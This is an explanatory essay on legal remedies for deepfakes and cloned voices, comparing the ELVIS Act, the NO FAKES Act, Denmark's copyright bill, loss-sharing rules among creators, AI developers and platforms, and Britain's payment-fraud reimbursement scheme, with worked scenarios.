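Jason Isbell and several other musicians filed a proposed class action in Massachusetts against Suno, which makes an AI music generator, accusing it of extracting and exploiting their identifying attributes (Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*). Suno may be harder to sue successfully than Lovo, which allegedly sold clones of two particular actors' voices. The musicians will probably have to show that Suno used their identities and didn't just learn a style from their songs.

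Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, goes further than most state laws. It protects a person's name, picture and voice, including simulations of their voice. The person can sue anyone who knowingly makes their voice or likeness available to the public without permission. They can also sue a company that distributes software whose main purpose or function is producing a person's likeness or voice without permission. A record company can sue on behalf of a musician who has signed an exclusive contract with it. The Act exempts uses such as news, commentary, satire and parody, to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

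An adapter trained to copy one singer's voice fits the provision on software well. The developer of a general-purpose model can argue that its product has many other functions, so the provision mostly applies to makers of specialised tools.

### The NO FAKES Act

The US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would create a similar right nationwide, allowing everyone to authorise or refuse highly realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance, whether or not the use was commercial. The bill would also count as intellectual property law under Section 230, so platforms couldn't use that statute to defeat these claims.

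The former colleague in the earlier example could sue the man who posted a fake of her. She could sue the platform only if it had received a proper notice and failed to remove the fake as soon as technologically and practically feasible. Platforms that mainly carry users' uploads would also have to remove later copies with the same digital fingerprint, but they would have no other duty to look for replicas.

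A woman depicted in a fake could rarely sue the developer of the tool that made it. The bill protects developers unless the tool's main purpose is to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", it has little other commercial use, or somebody markets it for that purpose. The developer of an adapter made to depict one actress clearly risks liability, but a nudification site that accepts anyone's photograph might argue that it wasn't designed for any identified person. The bill also concerns replicas that people make available to the public, so she probably couldn't claim damages from a man who made a fake of her and kept it to himself.

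An individual who posted a fake would owe $5,000 per work or the victim's actual losses plus the poster's profits, whichever was greater. A platform that had made no good-faith effort to comply could owe $5,000 for each copy or display, up to $750,000 per work. A winning plaintiff would also recover lawyers' fees.

The subpoena may be the most useful provision for an ordinary victim. She could ask a court clerk to order the platform to identify whoever posted the fake, and the clerk would have to issue the order if her paperwork was complete. That would help the many victims who don't know who made the images. But a platform can disclose only what it has, which may be a false name and a disposable email address.

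The right lasts ten years after death. Heirs can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years, if they show that they have recently authorised public use of the likeness. King's estate could probably show that, but the family of a woman who never appeared in an advertisement or a film could not.

### Parody, news and an objection in the Senate

The NO FAKES Act exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, unless the replica is sexually explicit. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill in June 2026. On 30 September its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, asked the full Senate to pass it without a formal vote, but a single objection, from Senator Ted Cruz, blocked it.

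Cruz argued that the bill could cover satire from sites like The Onion, or the AI videos that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Chris Coons, another sponsor, called it the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it first.

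Cruz's worry is reasonable despite the exception for satire, because a platform has to apply the exception before any court does. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a video isn't a digital replica would owe only actual damages. The bill gives no similar protection to a platform that recognises a realistic replica but reasonably and wrongly believes it is parody, so the safe choice would be to remove the video.

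According to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the 2026 version lets the person who posted the video contest its removal, which earlier drafts did not. But he would have to accept that he could be sued in federal court and sign the counter-notice in front of a notary, while the person who asked for the removal needs only an electronic signature. The platform could restore the video after 14 days at the earliest, by which time a topical joke may be out of date.

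On the other hand, anyone who knowingly sends a false notice would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith would count as a knowing falsehood. The Take It Down Act has no comparable penalty. A frightened 16-year-old might find it hard to judge whether a classmate's video counts as parody, though she wouldn't have to make that judgment if the video were sexually explicit.

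### Denmark's bill

Denmark wants to use its copyright law to give people control over realistic imitations of themselves. The political parties agreed on the idea in June 2025. The government missed two planned starting dates in 2026 before introducing a bill that October. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes the law will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Somebody once turned a picture of Stampe into a video without her consent.

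Axelsson explains in *Owning the Self* that the 2025 proposal would let people claim compensation even if a fake had not damaged their reputation, and would make platforms liable if they failed to act on a notice. The first change would help victims of sexual fakes that nobody believes are real.

Platforms would receive notices under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires a person reporting illegal content to explain precisely why it is illegal, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The new right should make this easier, because a woman could say that the picture is a realistic imitation and that she never agreed to it, without having to show that it was defamatory. Platforms that ignored notices could face fines. But Denmark's culture ministry, Kulturministeriet, acknowledges that the rules apply only in Denmark, so a picture removed there might still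 be visible in other countries.

Denmark's deepfake bill allows satire, parody and political or social criticism, except for misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). This limit could be difficult to apply because a moderator would have to judge both whether a video was satirical and how dangerous it was.

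Some critics think copyright is the wrong tool. A written question in Folketinget, Denmark's parliament, cites the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz and asks why a law meant to stop sharing should rely on a system that encourages sharing through licences and payment. Europeans have traditionally protected faces and voices with personality rights, which people can't transfer. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) calls the Danish approach a significant departure from that tradition.

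The practical danger is that people will sign away control of their own faces. The NO FAKES Act tries to prevent this by banning the sale of the right during a person's lifetime. A licence could last no more than ten years and would have to describe the intended uses. For a child, the limit would be five years, and a court would have to approve the licence. Collective bargaining agreements would be exempt from these limits.

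| Law | Uses covered | Can the person sue a platform? | Can the person sue a toolmaker? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State right of publicity | Mostly commercial | Depends on the federal court | Rarely | In force, but varies by state |
| ELVIS Act | Commercial and other public uses | Uncertain because of Section 230 | Yes, if the tool is mainly for unauthorised likenesses | In force in Tennessee |
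| NO FAKES Act | Public use of realistic replicas | Yes, after an ignored notice | Only for tools aimed at identified people | Stalled in the Senate |
| Danish bill | Sharing realistic imitations | Yes, after an ignored notice | The bill is about sharing | Introduced in October 2026 |

### Goodyear's case for an old right

In *Dignity and Deepfakes*, Goodyear, a professor at New York Law School, argues that American courts could provide much of this protection without Congress. In the late nineteenth century, Kodak's portable camera let amateurs photograph people without permission, and newspapers spread the pictures. The lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis responded in 1890 by proposing a right to privacy, and the right of publicity grew out of it. Goodyear argues that generative models and the internet have recreated the same problem of easy copying combined with mass distribution.

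Most existing claims deal with only part of that problem. A claim for defamation or emotional distress recognises the injury to a person's dignity, but Section 230 prevents her from using it against a platform. Section 230 doesn't block copyright and trademark claims, but they exist to protect something other than dignity. The right of publicity has features of both privacy and intellectual property, so Goodyear thinks it could recognise the injury to dignity and also be used against platforms.

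Goodyear proposes two steps. Courts would first accept that the right of publicity is intellectual property, as the federal appeals court in Philadelphia did in *Hepp*. Platforms would therefore have to remove unlawful fakes once they knew about them or risk liability, much as they do with trademark infringements. Second, courts would stop requiring a commercial use, a limit that became more common during the twentieth century, so that the right covered sexual fakes again. He prefers this to the Take It Down Act partly because the right of publicity protects more than intimate images, and partly because courts have already built free speech limits into it.

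The history is persuasive, but the two steps conflict. The easiest way to persuade a court that the right is intellectual property is to point to the commercial value of a famous face. Goodyear would then extend the right to people whose faces have no commercial value. A platform would reply that a schoolgirl's claim for humiliation is really a privacy claim, which Section 230 blocks.

Courts in California would be a particular problem because the Ninth Circuit limits the intellectual property exception to federal law. The NO FAKES Act would avoid both difficulties because it is federal and is expressly labeled an intellectual property law. One senator can't block Goodyear's route, but courts would have to adopt it state by state.

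### Who can afford to use a right

The best argument for individual rights is that people object to different uses of their likeness, and nobody else can reliably guess which. A basketball player might enjoy a fan's video of him dunking on the moon but object to appearing in a gambling advertisement. A filter that treated both the same way would get one of them wrong. A right to control his likeness lets him refuse one use, ignore another and sell permission for a third.

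Calabresi and Hirschoff's test also depends on who can act on that knowledge, and the person depicted is poorly placed to do so. The NO FAKES Act and the Danish bill look like opt-in rules because they require permission to publish a realistic replica. Against a platform, however, they work much more like opt-out rules, because the platform can carry the fake until the person depicted finds it and complains.

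Lawsuits help famous people more than ordinary people. Suppose a case costs $40,000 to bring and has an even chance of success (invented figures). An athlete who could recover a lost endorsement fee of $1 million should sue. Under the NO FAKES Act, a schoolgirl who sued a classmate might win $5,000 and her lawyers' fees, but the classmate probably couldn't pay either amount. If she sued a platform that had removed the fake promptly, she would get nothing.

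The right is still worth something to her. A clear right makes a notice harder to ignore, and the threat of $750,000 in damages gives a platform a reason to answer it. But she would still bear the cost of finding fakes and sending notices unless somebody else took it on.

The NO FAKES Act would let an authorised representative send notices and request subpoenas, and would let a parent sue on a child's behalf. A charity or law clinic could therefore act for all 59 girls in the Pennsylvania school case, which would take much less work than 59 families each learning the process. The bill provides no money for this, but record companies already have a financial reason to do it for their musicians.

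## Dividing the cost among several parties

Often several companies could have stopped a fake, and the person who made it can't pay. A court or legislature then has to decide how much the victim can collect from each company and how the companies divide the cost among themselves.

### Splitting a $50,000 loss

Suppose a sexual fake causes $50,000 of harm, and a court finds the creator 60 per cent responsible, the operator of the image generator 25 per cent and the platform where it was posted 15 per cent, but the creator has no money.

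If the law limits each party's liability to its own share, the victim collects $20,000 from the companies and bears the creator's unpaid $30,000 share herself. Under joint and several liability, she can demand the whole $50,000 from either company. A company that pays more than its share can then seek contribution, or partial repayment, from others who are also responsible. Courts often divide a penniless party's share among the rest in proportion to their own shares.

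A legislature can also channel liability, making one party liable to victims for all the harm. Treaties on nuclear accidents, for example, direct claims to the reactor's operator rather than the companies that supplied its parts. The law can let that party recover some of the money from others, as in the last row of the table.

| Rule | Victim receives | Operator bears | Platform bears |
|---|---|---|---|
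| Each party pays only its share | $20,000 | $12,500 | $7,500 |
| Full liability with contribution | $50,000 | $31,250 | $18,750 |
| The same, but Section 230 protects the platform | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Liability channelled to the operator, which recovers the platform's share | $50,000 | $42,500 | $7,500 |

The third row follows from a general limit on contribution. A company can usually claim contribution only from someone who was also liable to the victim, so shielding platforms from liability makes developers pay more.

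These rules also affect prevention. Suppose the operator could have prevented the fake's $50,000 of harm by spending $20,000. That would have been worthwhile, but an operator that pays only its own share would save just $12,500, so it wouldn't spend the money. With full liability and contribution, it would save $31,250, which is enough to justify the expense.

The objection to full, or joint and several, liability is that a company responsible for a quarter of the harm can end up paying for all of it because it is the only party with money. Tech Brew's *Who should be responsible for stopping political deepfakes?* (2024) quotes a lawyer for an identity verification company as saying, "Who has the most money to go after is my question." Many American states have restricted joint and several liability because of this objection.

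The Restatement (Third) of Torts recommends keeping joint and several liability for a party that failed to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong. That describes an operator that had no filter to stop a user from generating a fake nude image of a stranger, although state courts don't have to follow the Restatement.

### Indemnities, safe harbours, insurance and funds

Companies can also move costs by contract, using an indemnity, which is a promise to cover somebody else's liability. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the models. Such a clause doesn't limit a victim's rights, because she never agreed to it. It can work well when the user is a solvent business that builds an app on the model and controls the app's filters, but it is worth nothing when the user is an anonymous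 hobbyist.

A safe harbour gives companies certainty, but it leaves victims without compensation when a fake gets past the listed precautions. Companies also have little reason to do more than the list requires, so somebody has to keep it up to date. A legislature could instead exempt companies that take the listed precautions from fines but still make them compensate victims.

Insurance makes payment more likely if a small company fails, and an insurer can charge less for a service with good filters. But insurers generally don't cover a customer's own deliberate crimes, so insurance won't pay the creator's share. Insurance also gives the company less reason to take care if the premium is the same whatever the company does.

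A compensation fund can pay victims without a lawsuit. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. In the earlier example, $14 million of harm a year remained after both the filter and the screening. If the services had 100 million users, a levy of 14 cents per user a year would cover that harm, but not the cost of running the fund.

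A fund financed by a levy on AI companies could pay victims even when nobody knew which generator had made the fake. However, a flat levy would charge careful and careless companies the same, so it would do nothing for prevention unless the rate rose with how often a company's generator had been misused.

### Britain's rule for payment fraud

Payment fraud offers evidence on loss sharing. In "authorised push payment" fraud, a thief tricks someone into sending money. Most cases don't require a synthetic likeness, but a theft using a cloned voice falls into this category if the victim makes a bank transfer.

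English courts have given these victims little help. Lui and Miglionico discuss two of the rulings in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a payment its customer has clearly authorised, even if a fraudster tricked her. In a 2025 case involving Santander, the High Court found that the bank holding a fraudster's account didn't have a close enough relationship with the victim to owe her a duty.

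Since October 2024, British banks and payment companies have had to reimburse victims of payment fraud. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) explains that this requirement replaced a voluntary code. The victim's bank pays her, then collects half from the bank that received the money.

The rule covers transfers between British accounts, and a bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent. The regulator cut the limit from £415,000 to £85,000 per claim after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. In the first six months, banks resolved nearly 86 per cent of claims within five days (Credit Connect, *£66m returned to APP scam victims*, 2025), far faster than a lawsuit could.

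Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) compares the reimbursement rule's first year with April to December 2023. Losses from comparable scams fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. Victims got back 65 per cent of all money lost in this kind of fraud, up from 54 per cent. For claims that the rule covers, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) puts reimbursement at 97 per cent.

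Much of the improvement seems to have come from making the receiving bank pay. Receiving banks had generally not compensated victims before, even though thieves collected the money through accounts at these banks. Firms told Frontier Economics that the rule strengthened the case for finding such "mule" accounts. Under an equal split, a bank gains from a precaution only if it prevents more than £2 of fraud for every £1 the bank spends, but that is still a much stronger incentive than receiving banks had before.

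Fraud rates fell most at the firms where they had been highest, which Frontier Economics takes as a sign that the rule was working. Some of this drop may have been chance, since unusually high rates tend to fall anyway.

Frontier Economics estimates that the rule raised firms' other costs, such as prevention and handling claims, by £44 million to £56 million a year. That leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million, not counting the distress that victims avoided. But losses on international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million a year. If that whole rise was fraud the rule had pushed abroad, the net benefit would become a net loss of £10 million to £22 million. The data can't show how much of the rise was displaced fraud.

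The PSR found no evidence of the customer carelessness that critics had expected, and its survey of more than 1,500 adults found that reimbursed victims felt more vigilant, according to FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*. Self-reported vigilance is weak evidence, though, and the rule is still new. Reimbursements reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest yet, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). This could mean that fraud is rising again or that more victims are claiming.

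### Bringing in the platforms

The British rule does not charge the social network where a scam began or the company whose tool cloned the voice. The PSR has called for a "step-change" from technology and telephone companies, and plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use.

In November 2025, European Union negotiators agreed on payment rules that require a bank to refund a customer tricked by someone posing as that bank. If a platform knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it, the bank can recover the money from the platform. The rules won't apply before 2027.

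Under this arrangement, the bank refunds the victim, so she doesn't have to sue a technology company to get her savings back. The claim against the platform passes to the bank, which can afford to pursue it and sees many similar frauds. But the refund doesn't cover money taken by a thief who poses as her grandson, and the platform owes nothing for a scam that nobody reported to it.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 puts duties on banks, telephone companies and digital platforms. Platforms must check that anyone advertising financial products holds an Australian licence, according to Lui and Miglionico. The Act doesn't guarantee victims a refund, but they can seek compensation from a company that broke its duties. This spares careful companies from paying for careless ones, but somebody has to establish which company failed.

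Singapore sets the order in which parties bear losses from certain phishing scams. A bank that neglected its duties pays first, and a telephone company that neglected its own pays next. If both did what the rules required, the customer bears the loss.

### The American impersonation rule

The United States has tried to cover suppliers through an FTC rule against posing as a government agency or a business. The FTC originally wanted the rule to apply to anyone who provided the "means and instrumentalities" for such fraud, such as someone selling fake badges for tax agents. Some commenters thought this too broad, and the final rule of February 2024 covered only the impostor, as Wiley explains in *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation Fraud Rulemaking*.

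The FTC immediately proposed a narrower version. *FTC Issues Supplemental Rulemaking to Combat Impersonation Fraud* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2024) reports that the proposal would forbid impersonating individuals and make suppliers liable if they had "knowledge or reason to know" that customers would use their goods or services for illegal impersonation.

The FTC's proposed impersonation regulation could cover an AI company or payment processor that knowingly helped a scammer, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI*, but the law firm couldn't predict how the agency would interpret "reason to know". A voice-cloning company that accepts a ticked box as proof of consent has good reason to suspect that some customers lie, even if it doesn't know of any particular theft.

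The FTC had only proposed this liability when Tech Brew reported in 2024 that it was final. An FTC agenda from autumn 2025 still listed the impersonation rule as a current rulemaking.

On 24 September 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on whether to update the rule to address platforms' role in scam advertising (FTC 2026). A platform's advertising software learns who responds to an advertisement and shows it to more people like them, so it shows scams to the people most likely to fall for them. In its notice, the FTC criticises platforms that profit from optimising advertisements "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate" (MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026)). The agency also made an argument similar to Calabresi's, complaining that technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk", according to Law360's *FTC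 Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*.

A request for comment is an early step, and the agency hasn't proposed specific wording. Its chairman had said of the problem in August that "it ain't getting fixed", and warned that companies could face lawsuits and penalties for ignoring fraudulent advertisements (Miller (2026), in *US FTC chair warns social media companies over scam ads*).

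Around that time, the agency had filed no enforcement action against Google or Meta over online scams, according to WSB-TV (2026). Google told the station that it had caught over 99 per cent of advertisements that broke its policies before anyone saw them, but that figure can't include scams Google never detected.

### Lui and Miglionico's case for sharing

Lui and Miglionico, law lecturers in Liverpool and Reading, propose that creators, software developers and social media platforms share the losses from deepfake scams according to how much each contributed. They cite the Silk Road drug market to show how hard it can be to find a creator. American authorities identified and convicted its anonymous operator, but this took several agencies and complex digital forensics, and few frauds would justify the expense.

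A scam can also depend on several companies' services. In June 2024, scammers showed a deepfake of Elon Musk on YouTube channels they had disguised as Tesla's. A QR code led viewers off YouTube to send cryptocurrency, and the scammers collected $50,000 in two hours. They relied on the fake video, the channels' large subscriber counts, and wallets that hid the money.

Lui and Miglionico would hold developers and platforms liable for negligence if they lacked reasonable safeguards. A developer should verify consent before its software copies an identifiable person's face or voice, and a platform should check that people who advertise investments are authorised to sell them.

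They admit that each party's share would be hard to determine and that sharing could dilute accountability. They also worry about overburdening AI companies and encouraging victims to sue everyone involved. Shares based purely on contribution would also leave the victim with the scammer's part of the loss, which would usually be the largest.

The concern about dilution is justified if each company pays so little that prevention isn't worth its cost, as in the $20,000 example. Each company may also wait for another to act, the problem that Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa identified. Specific duties help because a platform that must check advertisers' licences can't say it was relying on the bank.

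Britain's equal split avoids arguments over shares, but a careful bank pays as much as a careless one. Lui and Miglionico describe law professor Omri Ben-Shahar's alternative, in which a party's share falls as its measured safety record improves. A regulator could measure the records of large banks and platforms, but not those of anonymous scammers.

### A pupil and a classmate's photograph

Suppose a 14-year-old boy uploads a classmate's photo to a hosted nudification app and sends the result to his friends. The app's operator could have prevented this at the lowest cost by refusing to generate nude images of anyone, and it would have lost very little lawful business.

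The app store could also have tested the app. If testing an app costs $50 and the store tests 1,000 photo apps four times a year (invented figures), it spends $200,000 a year. At $50,000 an incident, preventing four incidents a year would cover that cost. The school could have taught its pupils that making these images is a crime. Such lessons cost little, but nobody knows how many fakes they would prevent.

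The boy is easy to find but almost certainly can't pay. Many American states make parents pay for a child's deliberate wrongs, but they usually cap the amount. The operator may be a small company abroad that ignores court orders.

When a manufacturer is absent, European product liability law lets a claimant turn to the importer and, in some circumstances, to the online marketplace that sold the product. A similar rule for apps would let a victim claim from the app store when she couldn't reach the app's operator. The store could then recover the money from the operator's future sales, because customers often pay through the store. This wouldn't work for a nudification tool that people reach through an ordinary website.

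### An adapter of an actress on a home computer

Suppose a man downloads an adapter trained on an actress's likeness from a model-hosting site and makes sexual images of her at home. The developer of the base model lost control of it when it released the weights, and no platform for posting images is involved unless he shares them.

The hosting site had the best opportunity to prevent misuse. The "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted had about 430 downloads each. If verifying consent cost $2 per adapter, as in the earlier fine-tuning example, that would be about half a cent per download. The site would also lose some harmless fan art.

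No way of splitting damages helps much here, because the actress will probably never learn of the pictures and so never sue. Even if she did find out, the uploader might be anonymous, the downloader might have broken no law by making pictures for himself, and the host would rely on Section 230. An indemnity from the uploader would be worthless to the host, and a compensation fund couldn't pay for images nobody had discovered.

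A regulator could still fine the site for distributing the adapter without consent, because the distribution is public and the regulator wouldn't have to prove what a particular user did later. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's proposed fine works the same way. Such a fine would prevent fewer fakes if users found the adapter in an archive abroad, and none of the money would go to the actress.

### A cloned voice and a pensioner's savings

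A thief clones a man's voice from an online video, telephones his grandmother and persuades her to transfer £20,000. A live consent check by the cloning service, costing about $2, might have stopped him. The telephone company could have checked whether the number on her screen was genuine, her bank could have delayed the unusual payment, and the receiving bank could have recognised that the account was being used to move stolen money. The grandmother could also have called her grandson back at no cost.

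The banks' precautions are the only ones here with a measured cost. If the British rule caused the whole fall in fraud that Frontier Economics reports, each extra pound firms spent prevented £1.30 to £1.70 of fraud.

In Britain, it is easy to make both banks pay. The pensioner should get her money back, less an excess of up to £100, with each bank paying about half. Lui and Miglionico mention a NatWest customer who lost £150,000 to a deepfake of the money-saving expert Martin Lewis. If the pensioner lost that much, the present cap of £85,000 would leave £65,000 uncovered unless the banks chose to pay more. The reimbursement rule wouldn't apply if she handed cash to a courier.

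An American pensioner would probably bear the loss herself. Federal law requires banks to refund electronic transfers that a customer didn't authorise, but generally not transfers she was tricked into making. The current impersonation rule doesn't help either, because it covers impersonation of government agencies and businesses, not of individuals like her grandson.

Neither country requires the cloning service to pay. Britain could let banks recover part of the refund from it, but a bank would have to prove which service made the voice, which is hard because few people record their phone calls. A levy on all cloning services would avoid that problem, though it would also make careful companies pay for thefts committed with open-weight models.

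### A realistic satire of a minister

A comedian posts a realistic video of a minister announcing a tax on umbrellas, with a caption that makes clear it is a joke. She could also put a label in the picture itself, which would take her almost no effort and would remain if somebody reposted the video without the caption.

A developer could prevent the video by refusing to depict politicians realistically. In 2024, Tech Brew asked several image generators for a picture of a presidential debate. Meta's produced a cartoon and Microsoft's drew two vaguely familiar figures, while Grok made near-photographic pictures of the candidates. Refusal is therefore technically easy, and its main drawback is that it also blocks satire.

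Sharing liability among several parties causes more lawful content to be wrongly blocked. Suppose a developer, a hosting site and a platform could each have to pay for a harmful political fake, so each plays safe and wrongly blocks one lawful satire in five. If their mistakes are independent, only 51 per cent of lawful satires get past all three.

Lui and Miglionico suggest that platforms permanently label parody instead of removing it. This burdens everyone much less, provided that the label is specific. In experiments they cite, general warnings about deepfakes made people distrust genuine political videos without helping them to recognise manipulated ones.

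The comedian is also easy to find, because she posts under her own name. If the video damages the minister's reputation, the minister can sue her for defamation, although an American official would have to prove that she knowingly or recklessly presented a falsehood as fact. If a stranger crops out the label and circulates the clip as news, the stranger is responsible for the deception and the platform can remove that copy. The minister's press office can also deny the umbrella tax within minutes, a remedy that most people depicted in fakes lack.
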